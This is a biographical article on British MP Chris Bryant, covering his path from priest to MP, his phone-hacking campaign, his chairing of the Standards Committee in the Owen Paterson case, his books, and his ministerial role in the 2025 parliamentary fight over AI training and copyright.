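# Chris Bryant: his career as MP, standards chair and minister

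## From the priesthood to Parliament, and his posts up to 2020

Sir Chris Bryant is a British Labour politician, a former Church of England priest and the MP for Rhondda and Ogmore in the South Wales Valleys. He has sat in the House of Commons since 7 June 2001. Andy Burnham made him Secretary of State for Northern Ireland on 20 July 2026, Burnham's first day as prime minister. It was Bryant's first cabinet post in 25 years as an MP, and he had been a minister for fewer than four of those years.

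A few parliamentary terms recur in accounts of his career. A backbencher is an MP who holds no government post and is not a party spokesperson. A shadow minister is an opposition MP who questions one minister and sets out the party's line on that minister's subject. A Minister of State is a middle-ranking minister, below the Secretary of State who heads the department. A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs that examines a department or subject and reports to the House of Commons.

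| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| 1986–89 | Curate, All Saints, High Wycombe |
| 1989–91 | Youth chaplain, Diocese of Peterborough |
| 1991–93 | Labour election agent, Holborn and St Pancras |
| 1993–94 | Local government officer, Labour Party headquarters |
| 1993–98 | Councillor, London Borough of Hackney |
| 1994–96 | Head of the London office, Common Purpose |
| 1998–2000 or 2001 | Head of European affairs, BBC |
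| June 2001 to now | MP for Rhondda (Rhondda and Ogmore since July 2024) |
| July 2001 – July 2005 | Member, Culture, Media and Sport Committee |
| Nov 2005 – June 2006 | Parliamentary private secretary to Lord Falconer |
| 2007–08 | Parliamentary private secretary to Harriet Harman |
| Oct 2008 – June 2009 | Deputy Leader of the House of Commons |
| June 2009 – May 2010 | Junior Foreign Office minister (Europe from October 2009) |
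| May 2010 – May 2015 | Shadow minister for, in turn, Europe, constitutional reform, home affairs, work and pensions, and culture |
| May – Sept 2015 | Shadow Culture Secretary |
| Sept 2015 – June 2016 | Shadow Leader of the House of Commons |
| Oct 2017 – Nov 2019 | Chair, Finance Committee |
| May 2020 – June 2022 | Chair, Committee of Privileges |
| May 2020 – Sept 2023 | Chair, Committee on Standards |
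| Sept 2023 – May 2024 | Shadow minister for creative industries and digital |
| July 2024 – Sept 2025 | Minister of State, DSIT (science and technology) and DCMS (culture) |
| Sept 2025 – July 2026 | Minister of State, Department for Business and Trade |
| 20 July 2026 to now | Secretary of State for Northern Ireland |

The sources disagree in places. The government's biography, *The Rt Hon Sir Chris Bryant MP*, says he chaired the Privileges committee until 2023, but the committee dates in Parallel Parliament's *Chris Bryant* end in June 2022. The biography also says Harman was Deputy Leader of the House when he assisted her, but she was Leader, as TheyWorkForYou's *Chris Bryant* lists. It is less certain when his BBC job ended. The biography says it ended when he was elected in 2001, but Bryant says it ended in 2000.

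### Priest, party worker, candidate

Bryant spent part of his childhood in Franco's Spain, went to a fee-paying school and read English at Oxford, where he held office in the university's Conservative Association. He then trained for the priesthood at Ripon College Cuddesdon. He later told a public inquiry that his training included nine months in Latin America, in Comas, then a shantytown in Lima, and at a human rights organisation in Buenos Aires (Bryant, in *First Witness Statement of Chris Bryant MP*). By the time he became a deacon in 1986, he had joined Labour. In an interview with Prospect, *Chris Bryant* (2026), he attributed the change to what he had seen of the miners' strike areas and of Peru and Argentina. It had persuaded him that human failings and the way society is organised cause poverty, rather than it falling on some people mysteriously.

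It did not make him a radical. He told Cunliffe (2025), in the New Statesman interview *Chris Bryant*, that socialism had to work "with the grain of humanity", and that a party in opposition is only "throwing snowballs at the guys on the bridge". This attitude, which owed much to Labour's defeat in 1992, helps explain why he later turned on two Labour leaders from opposite wings of the party.

He served as a curate, the assistant to a parish priest, in High Wycombe and then as youth chaplain in Peterborough. He left the ministry in 1991 because he was gay and did not want to hide it. In a 2010 interview quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Who is Chris Bryant, the new secretary of state for Northern Ireland?*, he said that the Church's position had hardened since his ordination and that "this isn't a battle I want to fight all my life". He told Remington (2025), in *From the altar to the front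 bench*, about gay clergy who went to Mykonos or Sitges once a year and spent the rest of the year alone.

He next worked as election agent in Holborn and St Pancras, which Frank Dobson held for Labour in 1992. An agent runs a candidate's campaign and is legally responsible for its spending. Bryant went on to party headquarters, Hackney council, and the London office of Common Purpose, an educational charity. In 1997 he stood for Parliament in Wycombe, where he had been a curate. He took 35.4% of the vote and lost to the sitting Conservative, although Labour won almost everywhere it hoped to that year. From 1998 he ran the BBC's lobbying in Brussels.

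Rhondda was one of Labour's safest seats, so the real contest in 2000 was for the party's nomination. Fifty-two people applied, and a local councillor was the favourite. Bryant had an English name and a private education, and had been a Conservative and a priest. To overcome these disadvantages, he telephoned and visited all the local members, according to *Book review* (Harries, 2025), a review of Bryant's memoir by the bishop who had ordained him. Someone else telephoned members to tell them that he was gay. Bryant recalled in PinkNews' *Labour's Chris Bryant claims a 'very senior figure in parliament' told him* (2020) that these calls helped him, because he did not want to start a doorstep conversation with his sexuality or deceive anyone about it, and the calls meant he had to do neither.

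At the 2001 election he won 68.3% of the vote and a majority of 16,047. In 2024 he won 47.8% and a majority of 7,790, with Reform UK second. The two results are not directly comparable because the 2024 seat included parts of Ogmore and Pontypridd, but 47.8% was his lowest share in seven general elections. His smallest majority was 7,455 in 2015, according to UK Parliament's *Chris Bryant Elections won*.

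### Phone hacking

Bryant joined the Culture, Media and Sport Committee within weeks of his election. On 11 March 2003 the committee took evidence on privacy and press intrusion from witnesses including Rebekah Wade (later Brooks), editor of *The Sun*, and Andy Coulson, editor of the *News of the World*. Both papers belonged to Rupert Murdoch's News International. Bryant asked whether they used private detectives, bugged people or paid the police. He was thinking of a fellow MP, Kevin Brennan, who had reported a mugging a few weeks earlier and promptly heard from a journalist who knew what was in his police statement.

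Wade replied, "We have paid the police for information in the past." Asked whether she would do it again, she said it depended. Coulson added that his paper would act within the law, and Bryant told him that police officers could not lawfully take the money.

The editor of a national newspaper had publicly admitted to what looked like a crime, and very little happened. The Independent's *Editor of 'The Sun' admits to paying the police for stories* reported it the next day, along with a News International statement that the papers no longer paid police. Bryant took the matter to successive Home Secretaries and raised it in the Commons a year later. Murdoch had declined to give evidence to the committee. Bryant suggested three times that it force him to attend, but no other member supported him.

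In November 2003 the *Mail on Sunday* printed a photograph of Bryant in his underwear from a gay dating site, and other papers covered the story for weeks. On 3 December, during this coverage, a man rang the phone company Orange, posing first as Bryant and then as one of its technicians, to get the PIN for Bryant's voicemail. "Phone hacking" mostly meant using such a PIN to dial in and listen to someone's stored messages. Bryant's majority rose slightly in 2005, although some commentators had expected the coverage to end his career.

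Bryant learned of the Orange calls only years later. In 2006 the police seized the notes of Glenn Mulcaire, a private investigator who worked for the *News of the World*. Mulcaire and the paper's royal editor went to prison in 2007, but the police did not inform most of the people who appeared in the notes. When *The Guardian* reported in July 2009 that there were many more victims, Bryant wrote to the Metropolitan Police the same day. Five months later they told him of a single sheet with his name and number on it, but refused his request for more.

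So in September 2010 he and others sought a judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. The first judge rejected their request on the written submissions in February 2011, accepting the police's claim that Bryant knew everything they had on him. Five weeks later officers showed him a second page. It had lines joining his number to 23 others, and an entry that read "Land Rover" with a duration of four minutes. Bryant had been buying a Land Rover on hire purchase. He argued that victims should be allowed to see the evidence because such a page might well mean nothing to a detective.

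In *Bryant & Ors v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*, Foskett (2011), the judge who reopened the case, had to decide only whether it was arguable. The claimants argued that Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to respect for private life, obliged the police to warn them. No earlier case covered the point. Foskett imagined a police force discovering that confidence tricksters were hacking the phones of old people's relatives to learn when the old people would be alone. He was inclined to think it at least arguable that the force would have a duty to warn them, and could not see that the principle in the claimants' case was so different.

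The police conceded before a full trial. On 7 February 2012 the High Court declared, in words that both sides had agreed, that the police had failed to take "prompt, reasonable and proportionate steps" to alert potential victims. The police apologised to each claimant and paid the costs, which The Independent's *Met admits illegally covering up hacking* put at up to £1 million. Inforrm's *Phone Hacking Judicial Review* (2012) records that the court said its declaration would set no precedent, so the claimants' solicitor claimed too much in saying that the duty to warn was now clear. Bryant separately won £30,000 and his costs from the newspaper. He told the inquiry that he could not have sued without lawyers who agreed to charge only if they won. This part of the campaign therefore owed little to his being an MP.

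Bryant could seek Commons debates on phone hacking because he was an MP. In September 2010 he persuaded the House to refer the hacking of members' phones to its Standards and Privileges Committee, which decided that such hacking could be a contempt of Parliament. The campaign was outside his front-bench brief, which was then Europe and soon afterwards constitutional reform. On 5 July 2011, the day after *The Guardian* reported that the *News of the World* had hacked the phone of the murdered schoolgirl Milly Dowler, he applied for an emergency debate under Standing Order 24. The rule lets any MP ask the House to set aside its planned business for an urgent matter.

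He opened the debate the next day by calling for a judge-led inquiry with power to take evidence on oath. He argued that it should start on the documents at once and hold its hearings after the police had finished. MPs laughed when he read out Wade's 2003 answer and her newer explanation that she had meant only a "widely-held belief" about payments and knew of no specific cases.

The prime minister announced the Leveson Inquiry into the press before the debate began, although some accounts say the debate produced it. Hansard's *Phone Hacking* records the Attorney General, Dominic Grieve, telling Bryant that the announcement had come "only a short time ago". Bryant's application may have added to the pressure for an inquiry, but the Dowler story would probably have been enough. In 2018 the government cancelled the inquiry's second part, which was to have covered corrupt payments to police,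 the subject of Bryant's original question.

### The Assaults on Emergency Workers (Offences) Act 2018

Any MP can propose a private member's bill, but most of these bills fail for lack of time. Backbenchers therefore enter a ballot each session, and the 20 whose names are drawn get priority on the Fridays that the Commons reserves for such bills. Bryant came top of the ballot in 2017. After consulting his constituents, he chose a bill on assaults on emergency workers, a cause with few opponents. Parallel Parliament lists four bills by Bryant, and this is the only one that became law.

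The Act created an offence of common assault or battery, the least serious kinds of assault, against an emergency worker on duty. Emergency workers include police and prison officers, firefighters, search and rescue crews and many NHS staff. The maximum sentence was 12 months in prison, compared with six for ordinary common assault. For more serious crimes, from actual bodily harm to manslaughter, the Act requires judges to treat the victim's job as a reason for a heavier sentence within the existing maximum.

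The headlines said that sentences would double. Hodge Jones & Allen's *Assaults on Emergency Workers (Offences) Act 2018*, a law firm's commentary, doubted that the change was so dramatic, and on the graver crimes the doubt is fair, because sentencing guidelines already told judges much the same thing. The new part was the higher maximum for minor assaults, and a maximum matters only if prosecutors and courts use it. The chair of the Police Federation, John Apter, made that point on 13 November 2018, the day the Act came into force, in Lander (2018), *Assaulting blue light workers becomes an aggravated offence*. (Royal Assent had come two months earlier, on 13 September.)

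A government letter of July 2018, which UK Parliament lists among the bill's papers, estimated that there would be 15,000 prosecutions. Even if that many took place, it would not show that the law had deterred anyone. Parliament raised the maximum sentence again, to two years, in 2022.

### Two rebellions and a lost election

Bryant was slow to win promotion. In the BBC's *I felt phenomenal shame about being sexually abused, says Bryant*, he recalls Tony Blair apologising for leaving him out of a reshuffle and promising him a job "definitely next time". A year later Blair did the same, and consoled Bryant, who was 43, that he was still in his twenties. Bryant did become parliamentary private secretary to Lord Falconer, a role in which an MP serves as a minister's unpaid aide.

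In September 2006 he and another backbencher, Siôn Simon, organised a letter asking Blair to resign. Seventeen Labour MPs signed it, according to Politics.co.uk's *Chris Bryant*; others say 15. The signatories said they shared Blair's politics but complained that Labour was becoming less likely to win the next election under him. The letter leaked, a junior minister and six private secretaries resigned, and on 7 September Blair said that the coming party conference would be his last as leader. He had already promised not to fight another election, but the letter brought his departure forward.

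As prime minister, Gordon Brown gave Bryant his first ministerial jobs. Bryant became Deputy Leader of the House in October 2008, helping to manage government business in the Commons, and then took a junior post at the Foreign Office, to which Brown added responsibility for Europe in October 2009. Labour lost office seven months later, so he had little time to make a mark. Bryant, who would later judge other MPs' conduct, was himself caught up in the expenses scandal of 2009. He had claimed more than £92,000 over five years and had twice "flipped" his second home, changing which property he designated for the allowance.

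Bryant then spent five years in junior shadow posts. He joined the shadow cabinet in May 2015 as Shadow Culture Secretary and moved to Shadow Leader of the House when Jeremy Corbyn became leader that September. He resigned on 26 June 2016, three days after the Brexit referendum, in one of many resignations aimed at forcing Corbyn out. In his resignation letter he blamed Corbyn's "ambivalent attitude" for helping Leave to win, and he told the BBC that if Corbyn stayed he would be remembered as "the man who broke the Labour Party". Corbyn stayed, beat the challenger Bryant backed, and led Labour into the 2017 election, at which the Conservatives lost their majority. Bryant's own vote in Rhondda rose from 50.7% to 64.1%. The 2017 result made the warnings about Corbyn's electoral prospects seem wrong, but they seemed more justified after Labour's heavy defeat in 2019.

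As a backbencher, Bryant chaired the Finance Committee, which oversees the Commons' own budget, and he stood for Speaker when John Bercow retired in 2019. He promised to be "an umpire, not a player", to limit Prime Minister's Questions to 30 minutes and give backbenchers most of that time, and to call MPs by their relevance to the subject rather than their seniority. This programme suited people who thought Bercow had enjoyed the role too much. Sir Lindsay Hoyle beat him in the final ballot on 4 November 2019 by 325 votes to 213. Six months later Bryant became chair of the Committee on Standards.

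## Judging other MPs, and writing about Parliament

The Committee on Standards decides whether an MP has broken the code of conduct and recommends a penalty. In May 2020 Bryant also became chair of the Committee of Privileges, which investigates contempts of Parliament, such as deliberately misleading the House. The Committee on Standards considered his best-known case, that of Owen Paterson.

### How a complaint was handled

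A complaint went first to the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards, an independent officer of the House. For most of Bryant's time as chair, this was Kathryn Stone. She could also open a case herself. She wrote to the MP, asked questions, gathered documents and then decided whether there had been a breach. The process was inquisitorial, meaning that a single investigator collected and weighed the evidence for both sides. In an adversarial process, such as an English trial, two parties present rival cases and cross-examine each other's witnesses.

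Stone could settle a minor breach through "rectification", without involving the committee. For a serious breach, she drafted a memorandum, let the MP check it for errors, and sent it to the committee.

The committee had seven MPs and seven lay members from outside Parliament. In October 2021 the MPs were four Conservatives, two Labour members and one from the Scottish National Party (SNP). The committee took written evidence from the accused MP, usually agreed to a hearing in person, and could reject Stone's findings. If it found a serious breach it recommended a penalty, but only the House could suspend an MP. The government would normally table the motion for MPs to vote on. A suspension of ten sitting days or more triggers a recall petition. If a tenth of the constituency's voters sign it, the MP loses the seat and there is a by-election.

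Complaints of bullying and sexual harassment went to a different body, the Independent Expert Panel, which has no MPs on it and hears appeals. Paterson's defenders emphasized this difference in 2021.

### The case against Owen Paterson

Paterson was the Conservative MP for North Shropshire and a former cabinet minister. In September 2019 *The Guardian* reported that he had lobbied for two companies that were paying him, and Stone opened an inquiry a month later. Randox, a diagnostics company, paid him £8,333 a month for 16 hours' work, and Lynn's Country Foods, a meat processor, paid him £12,000 a year for 24 hours.

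The ban on paid advocacy, which the Committee on Standards' *Mr Owen Paterson* (2021) sets out in detail, forbids MPs to initiate any approach to ministers or officials that would benefit a paying client. An MP can break the ban even if the approach fails and the MP did not mean to profit. A narrow exception allows an MP to bring evidence of a serious wrong, if putting it right would benefit the client only incidentally.

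Paterson relied on this exception. He had told the Food Standards Agency about antibiotic residues in milk, for example, and said that his only motive was safety. He argued that "incidental" meant "as a consequence of". The committee replied that on this reading the exception would protect an MP who set out to benefit a client. It accepted that his first meeting with the agency about milk, in November 2016, was legitimate. But he had made 14 further approaches: three to the agency about Randox and milk, seven to the agency about Lynn's, and four to international development ministers about Randox's blood-testing technology.

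The committee revised some of Stone's findings. She had counted 25 business meetings in Paterson's parliamentary office, but the committee reduced the number to 16 after he gave further evidence. He had also failed to declare an interest in four emails he sent, which the committee treated as a minor breach. It listed as an aggravating factor that the companies paid him nearly three times his parliamentary salary. That looks wrong, because the fees he had registered came to about £112,000 a year, when an MP earned about £82,000.

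On 26 October 2021 the committee recommended suspending Paterson for 30 sitting days. Earlier cases of paid advocacy had led to suspensions of 18 days, 30 days and six months. The aggravating factors were the number of breaches, Paterson's insistence that he would do the same again, and his unsupported attacks on Stone's integrity. In mitigation, the committee considered the death of his wife, who had taken her own life in June 2020. Stone had suspended the inquiry after her death and resumed it only when Paterson's solicitor agreed. The committee was unanimous, BBC News (2021) reported.

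### The vote of 3 November 2021

Jacob Rees-Mogg, the Leader of the House, moved the motion to suspend Paterson and then used his speech to criticise the process, saying that Paterson had no right of appeal. Paterson had also named 17 witnesses, whom neither Stone nor the committee had questioned in person. The rules provided for an investigatory panel, in which the commissioner would sit with a legal assessor and a senior MP, and the accused could call and examine witnesses. Sir William Cash, a Conservative, pointed out that the committee could have required such a panel. He also complained that lay members had been in the majority when the committee agreed its report, because some MPs were absent.

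No commissioner or committee had ever used such a panel. Sir Bernard Jenkin, a Conservative member of the Committee on Standards, said this was because the commissioner would chair it and would probably reach the same conclusion.

Andrea Leadsom, a Conservative former Leader of the House, proposed an amendment to shelve the report and have a new committee of nine MPs review both the system and Paterson's case. The committee would have five Conservatives, including the chair, John Whittingdale, who would have a casting vote, and no lay members.

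Bryant, who spoke last, said he had given no broadcast interviews on the matter because the committee's chair was a servant of the House, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2021). His argument about the witnesses was much stronger than his critics'. The committee had read and published all their statements, as many courts and tribunals do, and he said that fairness did not require cross-examination. The committee's report contained an even stronger argument, which was that seven of the 14 approaches were letters or emails Paterson had written himself. His witnesses' statements about his motives could not change what those messages said, and the rule did not depend on motive.

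Bryant was less convincing on appeals. He said that Paterson had already had one, by challenging Stone's findings before the committee. Rees-Mogg answered that the House voted on the committee's report, not on Stone's, so the committee was not an appeal body. There was certainly no appeal against the penalty the committee recommended, and Bryant conceded that perhaps there should be.

His main objection, though, was to changing the rules mid-case to help a named person. He had also opposed a retrospective change that would have exposed another MP, Rob Roberts, to a recall petition. He quoted Leadsom's own 2019 praise for the balance of seven MPs and seven lay members. If her amendment passed, he said, the public would think of them as "the Parliament that licensed cash for questions", a reference to a 1990s scandal in which MPs took money to ask questions in the House.

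The House of Commons' *Votes and Proceedings* (2021) records that the amendment passed by 250 votes to 232, and the amended motion by 248 to 221. Thirteen Conservatives voted against the amendment. Full Fact's *BBC presenter corrects false claim about Owen Paterson vote* (2021) found that the party had imposed a three-line whip, the strictest instruction a party gives its MPs, and that a BBC presenter had wrongly called it a free vote. After the votes, Bryant told the House that his committee still existed and would meet on Tuesday.

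The government gave way the next day. Labour and the SNP refused to join the new committee, and Lord Evans, who chaired the separate Committee on Standards in Public Life, condemned the plan. Rees-Mogg told MPs that the link between Paterson's case and reform of the system "needs to be broken". Bryant offered to have his committee produce a fresh report within days, so that the House could deal with Paterson separately. He also asked for careful language during the exchange, which appears in Streetguide's *Business of the House* (2021). Rees-Mogg reminded him that he had gone on the radio that morning and compared the vote to Russia.

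Boris Johnson, the prime minister, promised a new vote on the suspension, and Paterson resigned as an MP the same day, according to Channel 4 News' *Tory MP Owen Paterson resigns amid backlash over lobbying row* (2021). Paterson therefore never served the suspension. The boycott probably did more to bring about the reversal than Bryant's speech, which had failed to win the vote. Rees-Mogg accepted that a committee could not work effectively without opposition members.

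On 16 November the House cancelled its earlier decision and approved the original report without a division. Bryant had supplied the wording of the motion. In his speech that day, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Committee on Standards Debate* (2021), he said the government had been wrong to whip the vote and to call for Stone to resign, and that the affair had done Paterson and his family no favours. The Liberal Democrats won the North Shropshire by-election a month later.

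### What changed in the rules

Bryant's committee was already reviewing the code of conduct, and now asked a senior judge, Sir Ernest Ryder, to examine the procedure. Bryant opposed an adversarial system. He argued that every accused MP would need a lawyer, which would favour rich MPs, and that cases would take longer and cost more without being fairer.

Ryder recommended a formal right of appeal, which the Leader of the House, Penny Mordaunt, put to MPs on 18 October 2022 (Parallel Parliament, 2022). The Independent Expert Panel would hear appeals against both the committee's findings and its penalties. The same changes abolished the investigatory panels, as a memorandum by the Clerk of the House explains (Benger, 2022). Paterson's defenders had been right that the system needed a proper appeal, although they had gone about introducing it very badly. The inquisitorial system stayed in place,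 as Bryant had wanted.

MPs also accepted an amendment from the Liberal Democrat Wendy Chamberlain to stop members voting on motions about their own conduct. The Liberal Democrats' *Anti-sleaze amendment passed to stop MPs "marking their own homework"* compares such votes to letting a defendant sit on the jury.

The new code of conduct, which took effect on 1 March 2023, bans MPs from giving paid parliamentary advice, including as strategists or consultants. The ban might not have ended Paterson's contracts. A Randox manager described him as an ambassador and adviser who did not normally deal with government, and the lobbying was already against the rules. Another change, closer to his case, protects MPs from a finding of breach if they ask the registrar of members' interests for advice before acting and follow it, as PoliticsHome's *New Code of Conduct for MPs will tighten loopholes and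 improve standards* explains. Paterson had not asked whether his approaches were allowed.

The committee did not get everything it wanted. The government's motion removed the committee's own explanations of how the Seven Principles of Public Life, general standards such as selflessness and honesty, apply to MPs (Mordaunt, 2022, *2022 Statement on Code of Conduct and Guide to the Rules*).

### Standing aside from the Johnson inquiry

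In April 2022 the House asked the Committee of Privileges to investigate whether Johnson had misled it about parties in Downing Street during the Covid lockdowns. Bryant had already given his views on the affair publicly, so he took no part. Harriet Harman, whose parliamentary aide he had once been, took over as chair in June. Bryant had good reason to stand aside, but Johnson's supporters still accused the inquiry of bias, citing Harman's own tweets.

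Bryant remained chair of the Standards Committee until September 2023, when he returned to Labour's front bench. The government's biography therefore has the right year for that committee but not for the Privileges Committee.

### Criticisms of his own conduct

Bryant's expenses before 2009 are an obvious difficulty for someone who later judged other MPs. After he changed his designated second home, his claims for mortgage interest rose from £7,800 to £12,000 a year. He also claimed £6,400 for stamp duty and other fees on his most recent purchase. The rules of the time let MPs change the designation, which is a fair defence against a charge of breaking them but a weaker one by the standard his committee applied to Paterson, that an MP should be able to tell a private interest from the public one.

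Bryant clashed with the Speaker, Sir Lindsay Hoyle, in December 2020, seven months after becoming chair of the Committee on Standards. He was heckling Johnson from near a door of the chamber, and Hoyle told him to move to a seat because of the social distancing rules. Some of those present thought Bryant swore at Hoyle as he left, but Bryant denied it. Hoyle called his behaviour disgraceful, and when Bryant came back the two appeared to argue at the Speaker's chair. The scene was more awkward because Hoyle had beaten Bryant in the contest for Speaker a year earlier.

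The false statement about Nigel Farage is more serious. In March 2022 Bryant wrongly told the Commons that the Russian state had paid Farage, the former leader of the UK Independence Party, more than £500,000. He corrected the record in July 2023, 16 months later, and was chair of Standards throughout that time. Farage could not sue him because parliamentary privilege protects what MPs say in the chamber. An MP with that protection has all the more reason to check such a claim first and to correct it quickly.

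### The books

In his speech on Paterson, Bryant twice mentioned that Parliament had first banned paid lobbying in 1695. He had by then written a two-volume history of Parliament. Counting each volume separately, he has published ten books since 1996.

*Code of Conduct: Why We Need to Fix Parliament* (2023) draws on Bryant's time as chair. He blames recent misconduct partly on individuals and partly on the government's power over the Commons. Ministers control most of the timetable, and party leaders hand out the jobs that ambitious MPs want. In the Paterson vote, for example, the government controlled the motion and whipped its MPs to block it. Bryant wants tighter limits on outside work and more say for the House over its own business. He also wants ministers to declare hospitality under the same rules as other MPs, and MPs to correct false statements promptly.

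Some of this has happened. In October 2023 the Commons agreed to let backbenchers formally correct the official record, as ministers already could. After Labour won the 2024 election, MPs narrowed the exceptions to the ban on paid advice, and the government moved to monthly publication of ministers' gifts and hospitality. But the government, which by then included Bryant as a minister, kept its control of the Commons timetable.

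The histories share his interest in how institutions treat people and protect themselves:

- *Parliament: The Biography* (2014) follows Parliament from its medieval origins and presents its growth as a matter of accident and self-interest more than of design.
- *Entitled* (2017) is a hostile history of the British aristocracy. Bryant argues that it acquired and kept its wealth by looking after itself, whatever it said about public service.
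- *The Glamour Boys* (2020) is about a group of MPs, several of them gay or bisexual, who opposed the appeasement of Hitler at a time when sex between men was a crime.
- *James and John* (2024) tells the story of James Pratt and John Smith, whom the state hanged in 1835. They were the last men executed in England for sodomy.

*A Life and a Half* (2025), the memoir that Harries reviewed, is mostly about Bryant's life before he entered Parliament. His earlier books were *Possible Dreams* (1996), a history of the British Christian socialists, and biographies of the Labour chancellor Stafford Cripps (1997) and the actor turned Labour MP Glenda Jackson (1999).

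## Minister for data and creative industries: AI training and copyright

As shadow minister for creative industries and digital from September 2023, Bryant debated a Conservative data bill with Sir John Whittingdale, the minister responsible for it. The bill fell when the 2024 election was called. Labour brought most of it back, and in February 2025 the two men debated it again, this time with Bryant as the minister.

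Bryant became a Minister of State in two departments on 8 July 2024. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) he was responsible for data protection and telecoms, and at the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) he was responsible for the creative industries, arts and tourism. On 7 May 2025 he told MPs that "they will get two bouts of me today", because he was answering for DCMS and then opening a debate for DSIT.

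Bryant's two briefs conflicted on AI. Developers train their models by copying huge quantities of text, pictures and recordings, and DSIT wanted more of them to do this in Britain. DCMS represented the industries that own much of this material and employ about 2.4 million people. Feryal Clark, a junior minister at DSIT under the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was responsible for AI policy itself, which was in neither of Bryant's briefs.

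Outside AI, the main result of these 14 months was the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which Bryant helped take through the Commons. It lets ministers extend to other industries the kind of secure data sharing that banks already offer, and it sets common standards for NHS computer systems. The Act also created an offence of creating or requesting a sexually explicit deepfake of an adult without consent. Bryant gave most of the credit for the new offence to a Conservative peer, Baroness Owen. The Act is better known for the issue of AI and copyright, which was not in the bill when it was introduced.

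### The consultation of December 2024

On 17 December 2024 the two departments launched a ten-week consultation on copyright and AI. They preferred a package of three measures. Input transparency would require developers to disclose which works they had trained on and how they obtained them. Rights reservation would let copyright owners exclude their works from training unless a developer paid for a licence. A text and data mining exception would let developers copy any unreserved work without permission.

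Most people called this an opt-out, but Bryant avoided the term and argued that, if reserving rights were easy enough, "opt out might look remarkably like opt in".

He made the case for the package to MPs the next day, in a statement recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He said copyright owners and AI developers were fighting in the courts of several countries over what the law allowed, and neither could wait for the results. If Britain required explicit permission for every work, he argued, foreign developers would keep training abroad on British material but might not be able to offer their products in the UK, and British developers would suffer most. He added that the three measures depended on one another, and that the government would not proceed without a simple technical system for people to reserve their rights.

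No such system existed. Bryant had spent part of the previous weekend online pretending to be various musicians and artists who wanted to reserve their rights, and found the process "phenomenally difficult and complicated". The usual method is a file called robots.txt, which tells automated programs which parts of a website to leave alone. Many companies ignore it, and it does not protect a picture on somebody else's site. Bryant also asked an AI tool for a painting in the style of Bridget Riley. The result was "shockingly bad", but he wanted to know whether the tool had been trained on Riley's work and whether she had been paid. Peers spent the following spring trying to make companies answer such questions.

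Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, said the government had already picked a side, and that an opt-out would put the burden of protecting work on the people who made it. He also asked for more time, since the consultation ran over Christmas. Bryant refused, pointing out that Spencer had just complained of delay.

Victoria Collins, for the Liberal Democrats, said the law was perfectly clear that commercial developers needed a licence. She asked for an example of an opt-out that had protected anyone. "No, there are not," Bryant replied, according to Streetguide's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The admission was awkward because his preferred option depended on an effective opt-out.

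On 27 January 2025, Whittingdale argued that copyright protects people automatically unless they give it up, and that an opt-out would make them ask for protection. This objection would have applied even if the technology worked. He said photographers might have to reserve every picture they had ever taken, and someone could photograph a painting and post it online, where the painter had no control over it. When Whittingdale turned to robots.txt, Bryant interrupted to say "It's useless." The exchange is in Parallel Parliament's *Royal Albert Hall Bill [Lords]* (2025), which collects the two men's debates.

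The government's account of the law also shifted. In his written statement launching the consultation, *AI and Copyright Consultation* (UK Parliament, 2024), Bryant described the application of copyright law to AI training as disputed and blamed "this uncertainty" for holding back both industries. By 22 May 2025 he was telling Whittingdale that he had expressly said in several debates that there was no uncertainty about the law as it stood. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because if the law was clear, the government had lost one of its main reasons for changing it.

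### The Kidron amendments

The data bill started in the Lords and contained nothing about copyright. Baroness Kidron, a film director and independent peer, saw it as the most readily available way to legislate on the issue. Peers backed her clauses requiring AI companies to respect UK copyright and disclose what material they had used, but the Commons removed them. The bill then entered ping-pong, the stage at which it passes between the two Houses until they agree on one text.

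| Date in 2025 | House | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Commons | Added new clause 16, an economic impact assessment within 12 months, without a vote |
| 12 May | Lords | Inserted 49B, under which ministers had to make transparency regulations |
| 14 May | Commons | Rejected 49B |
| 19 May | Lords | Inserted 49D, a revised version that gave ministers more time |
| 22 May | Commons | Rejected 49D by 195 votes to 124 |
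| 2 June | Lords | Inserted 49F, which required a draft bill on transparency |
| 3 June | Commons | Rejected 49F by 317 votes to 185 |
| 4 June | Lords | Insisted on 49F rather than take the government's alternatives, 49H to 49M |
| 10 June | Commons | Rejected 49F again and offered further reporting duties |
| 11 June | Lords | Accepted the Commons text |

The figures for 22 May and 3 June come from Beyond the Vote (2025), a site that tracks parliamentary divisions. Bryant led for the government on every Commons date except 22 May, when Kyle did.

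Kidron kept changing her amendment partly because of financial privilege, the Commons' claim to the final say over taxes and public spending. This claim rests on resolutions of 1671 and 1678. If a Lords amendment could cost public money, the Chair, advised by the clerks, declares that it engages privilege. The Commons can waive privilege, but if it does not, peers by convention do not send the same amendment back. Kidron's amendments 49B and 49D both engaged privilege. Pete Wishart of the SNP suspected a government manoeuvre. Bryant replied, correctly, that the decision was the Chair's, but the government did choose not to ask the House to waive privilege.

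Under the rule, any amendment from Kidron with proper enforcement would face an objection on grounds of financial privilege, because Bryant said that anything needing a system of enforcement was likely to cost money, according to Hansard as republished by Westminster Brief. But ministers could dismiss an amendment without proper enforcement as toothless, and Kyle made that complaint about 49D.

In a concession, the government cut the deadline for its impact assessment and its report on AI training from 12 months to nine and promised a progress statement after six. The report would also cover models trained overseas and how to enforce any new rules. Collins said on 10 June that the creative industries had gained "just three months".

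Kidron ended the dispute on 4 June by promising to accept whatever the Commons did next. If both Houses had kept insisting on their positions, the bill would have died. Bryant also warned that delay endangered the EU's renewal of its data adequacy decisions, which let personal data flow freely from the EU to Britain. The bill became law on 19 June (Vaz, 2025).

### How good were his arguments?

Bryant told MPs on 14 May that 49B "would do nothing today". He was right, because the regulations would have taken months to write. But the government's own plan was slower, with a report due within a year and then a bill with no set date. Spencer called this an odd way to approach legislating.

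Bryant also objected that the Lords clauses left ministers to write the law in regulations, which MPs can accept or reject but not amend. This was a better argument, since a duty to disclose would probably need a penalty and perhaps a new criminal offence. But on 4 March he had asked the committee examining the bill to give ministers wide powers to make regulations on data sharing. He said he was no great fan of such powers, but that they were important where technology was changing rapidly, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Chris Bryant contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025). That reasoning would seem to apply to AI too, since few technologies are changing faster.

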